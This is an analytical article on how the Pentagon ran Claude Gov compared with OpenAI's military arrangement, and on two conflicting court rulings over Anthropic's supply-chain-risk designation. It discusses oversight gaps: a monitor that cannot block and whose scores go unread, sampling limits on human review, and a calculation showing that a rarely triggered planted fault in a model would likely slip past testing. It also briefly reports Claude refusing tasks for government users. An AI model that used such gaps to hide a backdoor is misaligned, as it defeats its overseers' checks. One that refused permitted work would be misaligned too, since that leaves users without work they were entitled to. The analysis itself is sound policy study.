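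OpenAI also promises that its own staff with security clearances will be "in the loop", but they can't read everything. If the Pentagon sent 100,000 requests a day and ten cleared researchers could each read 200, they would cover 2% of the requests. This could deter abuse if the researchers choose which requests to read, but it would deter much less if the Pentagon chooses. OpenAI doesn't say who will choose.

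OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if it found a violation, but it may not be free to do so. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic suggests that the government might try to compel a company to keep supplying a model.

OpenAI's arrangement should catch careless or open violations and rules out some kinds of weapon, so "safety theater" is too harsh a description of its safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reportedly used that phrase in an internal memo just after losing the Pentagon's business to a rival. But the claim that OpenAI can "independently verify" its limits is too strong, because the limits depend on human decisions that aren't recorded on its servers.

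### How the Pentagon ran Claude

Claude Gov, the government version of Claude, also ran on servers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic nevertheless had far less control over it than OpenAI describes having over its own models. The Northern District of California compared Claude Gov with the commercial model, which has three layers of protection:

- Anthropic trains the model to behave well. Claude Gov had some of this training too.
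- The commercial model's safeguards can sometimes intervene, but Claude Gov had only a limited monitor, which recorded a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic couldn't read the scores, and the monitor couldn't block anything or affect the model.
- Users agree to a usage policy. For the Pentagon this was purely contractual, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and no direct view of how the Pentagon used the model.

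A user could therefore have broken the ban on mass surveillance without Anthropic learning of it. The only technical obstacle was the model's training, which might have led it to refuse. This supports OpenAI's criticism that other companies' military work relied mainly on usage policies.

Anthropic delivered a new version of the model in these steps:

1. Anthropic trained the new model and gave it to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors.
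2. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies tested its security. They also gave it prompts that imitated real tasks and compared its answers with those of people and earlier models. Anthropic neither ran nor supervised these tests.
3. If the model passed, the Pentagon approved it, and it replaced the old one completely.
4. From then on the model stayed fixed. Anthropic couldn't read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down.

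These facts come mostly from sworn statements by Anthropic executives, but the government did not dispute them. If Anthropic had discovered a serious fault in Claude Gov, it could have offered a repaired version and then waited, but it could not have rolled the model back in about a day, the way OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

| | Claude Gov | OpenAI's agreement, as OpenAI describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | Servers, through partners' platforms | Cloud only |
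| The provider's view of its use | None directly | Cleared staff "in the loop" |
| Automatic checks | Record scores that Anthropic can't read | OpenAI runs and updates them |
| New versions of the model | The Pentagon tests and approves them | Not described |
| The provider's power to stop use | None over a deployed model | Can end the contract after a violation |

The difference between the two arrangements comes from who operates the servers and the safeguards, since both keep the model off the weapon.

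Some users could also give up Claude more easily than others. The federal personnel office blocked it immediately after Trump's order, and other civilian agencies followed within days. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, probably because contractors had built Claude into systems already in use.

### Two rulings on one company

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and each designation went to a different court.

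| | District court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
| Result | Set the designation aside | Upheld the designation by 2–1 |

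In the district court, the Pentagon's case rested on a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also negotiating with Anthropic. Michael warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government later dropped this claim and argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version of the model.

Judge Rita Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic had no access to deployed models. The Pentagon decides when to install future versions, and it had offered no evidence that its tests would miss a planted fault. Many software suppliers could hide something harmful in an update, so the danger was not specific to Anthropic. She concluded that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, which violates the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair hearing. She also cited an email in which Michael told Anthropic,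 the day after the designation, that they were "very close" to a deal.

The appeal court, the D.C. Circuit, had asked both sides whether Anthropic could affect its models "before or after" handing them over, as the law firm Jones Walker noted in the spring. The firm expected the technical case for the designation to fail if the court read the evidence as Lin had. Instead, the majority relied on how Anthropic trains its models before delivery. According to the court, Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude that prevent it from doing certain tasks. It also trains Claude to follow a set of principles that it calls a constitution.

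Anthropic answered that it had no back door or remote kill switch. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's reply that the Pentagon can't use AI systems "trapped in amber". The Pentagon will need new versions, and Anthropic shapes each of them. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, had made the same point at the hearing in May. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that he said AI would be totally different in three months, so it hardly mattered whether the court considered the current model or the next one.

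The majority also held that the 2018 law doesn't require a bad motive. It wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", though it had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions".

The two courts also disagreed about some events. The majority faulted Anthropic because Claude had refused tasks for government users. Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model. The majority also cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Lin found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

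Judge Karen Henderson dissented from the appeal ruling. She argued that because the law lists "manipulate" after sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions, the word must mean something similarly subversive and deceptive. In her view, the law was never meant to cover a supplier that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. Her reading seems the more natural one, though the list also includes extracting data, which a supplier could do openly.

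The rulings conflict less on supply chain risk than their results suggest. The appeal court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, which requires an adversary. The rulings conflict more directly on free speech. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, while the appeal court's majority found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

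The majority was right about the technology. A trained tendency to refuse goes wherever the weights go, including onto an isolated military network that the supplier can't reach. Testing is also a weaker protection than Lin's ruling might suggest. Suppose that a supplier trained a model to fail on one prompt in a million, and that the Pentagon tested it with 10,000 prompts. The chance of finding the fault would be:

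1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%

But this is equally true of every company that trains models, and the government conceded to Lin that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. This is a much better reason for caution about all suppliers than for singling out Anthropic.

### What the appeal ruling means for other suppliers

The majority's reasoning could apply at least as well to OpenAI. Anthropic could influence Claude Gov only by training a new version, which the Pentagon could test and reject. OpenAI says it can update its classifiers itself, and a classifier that blocks a request denies the Pentagon a function of the product. If motive is irrelevant, OpenAI could be a supply chain risk because it controls the classifiers that enforce its limits.

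Henderson warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. That risk weakens OpenAI's promise, because a company that could lose its military business for blocking a request may let it through. The Pentagon has no reason to apply the designation to OpenAI while the two agree, and OpenAI has accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording that Anthropic refused. But they would be in disagreement whenever OpenAI had to use its classifiers against the Pentagon's wishes.

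CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) likewise warns of uncertainty for contractors. CCIA is a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case.

The government's supporters also have a reasonable concern. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. A commander can't rely on a model that might refuse an order. This is a good reason to buy from another supplier, which Lin's ruling allows the Pentagon to do, but a weaker reason to label the original one a threat to national security.

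The Pentagon could avoid depending on a supplier's later decisions by retraining an open-weight model on its own machines. A cloud-only rule would then offer no protection, because the Pentagon could copy the weights onto any device.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words suggest that it had other threats in mind. The case was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026)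 thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the court reverses this ruling too, the designation under the 2018 law stands, and the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.
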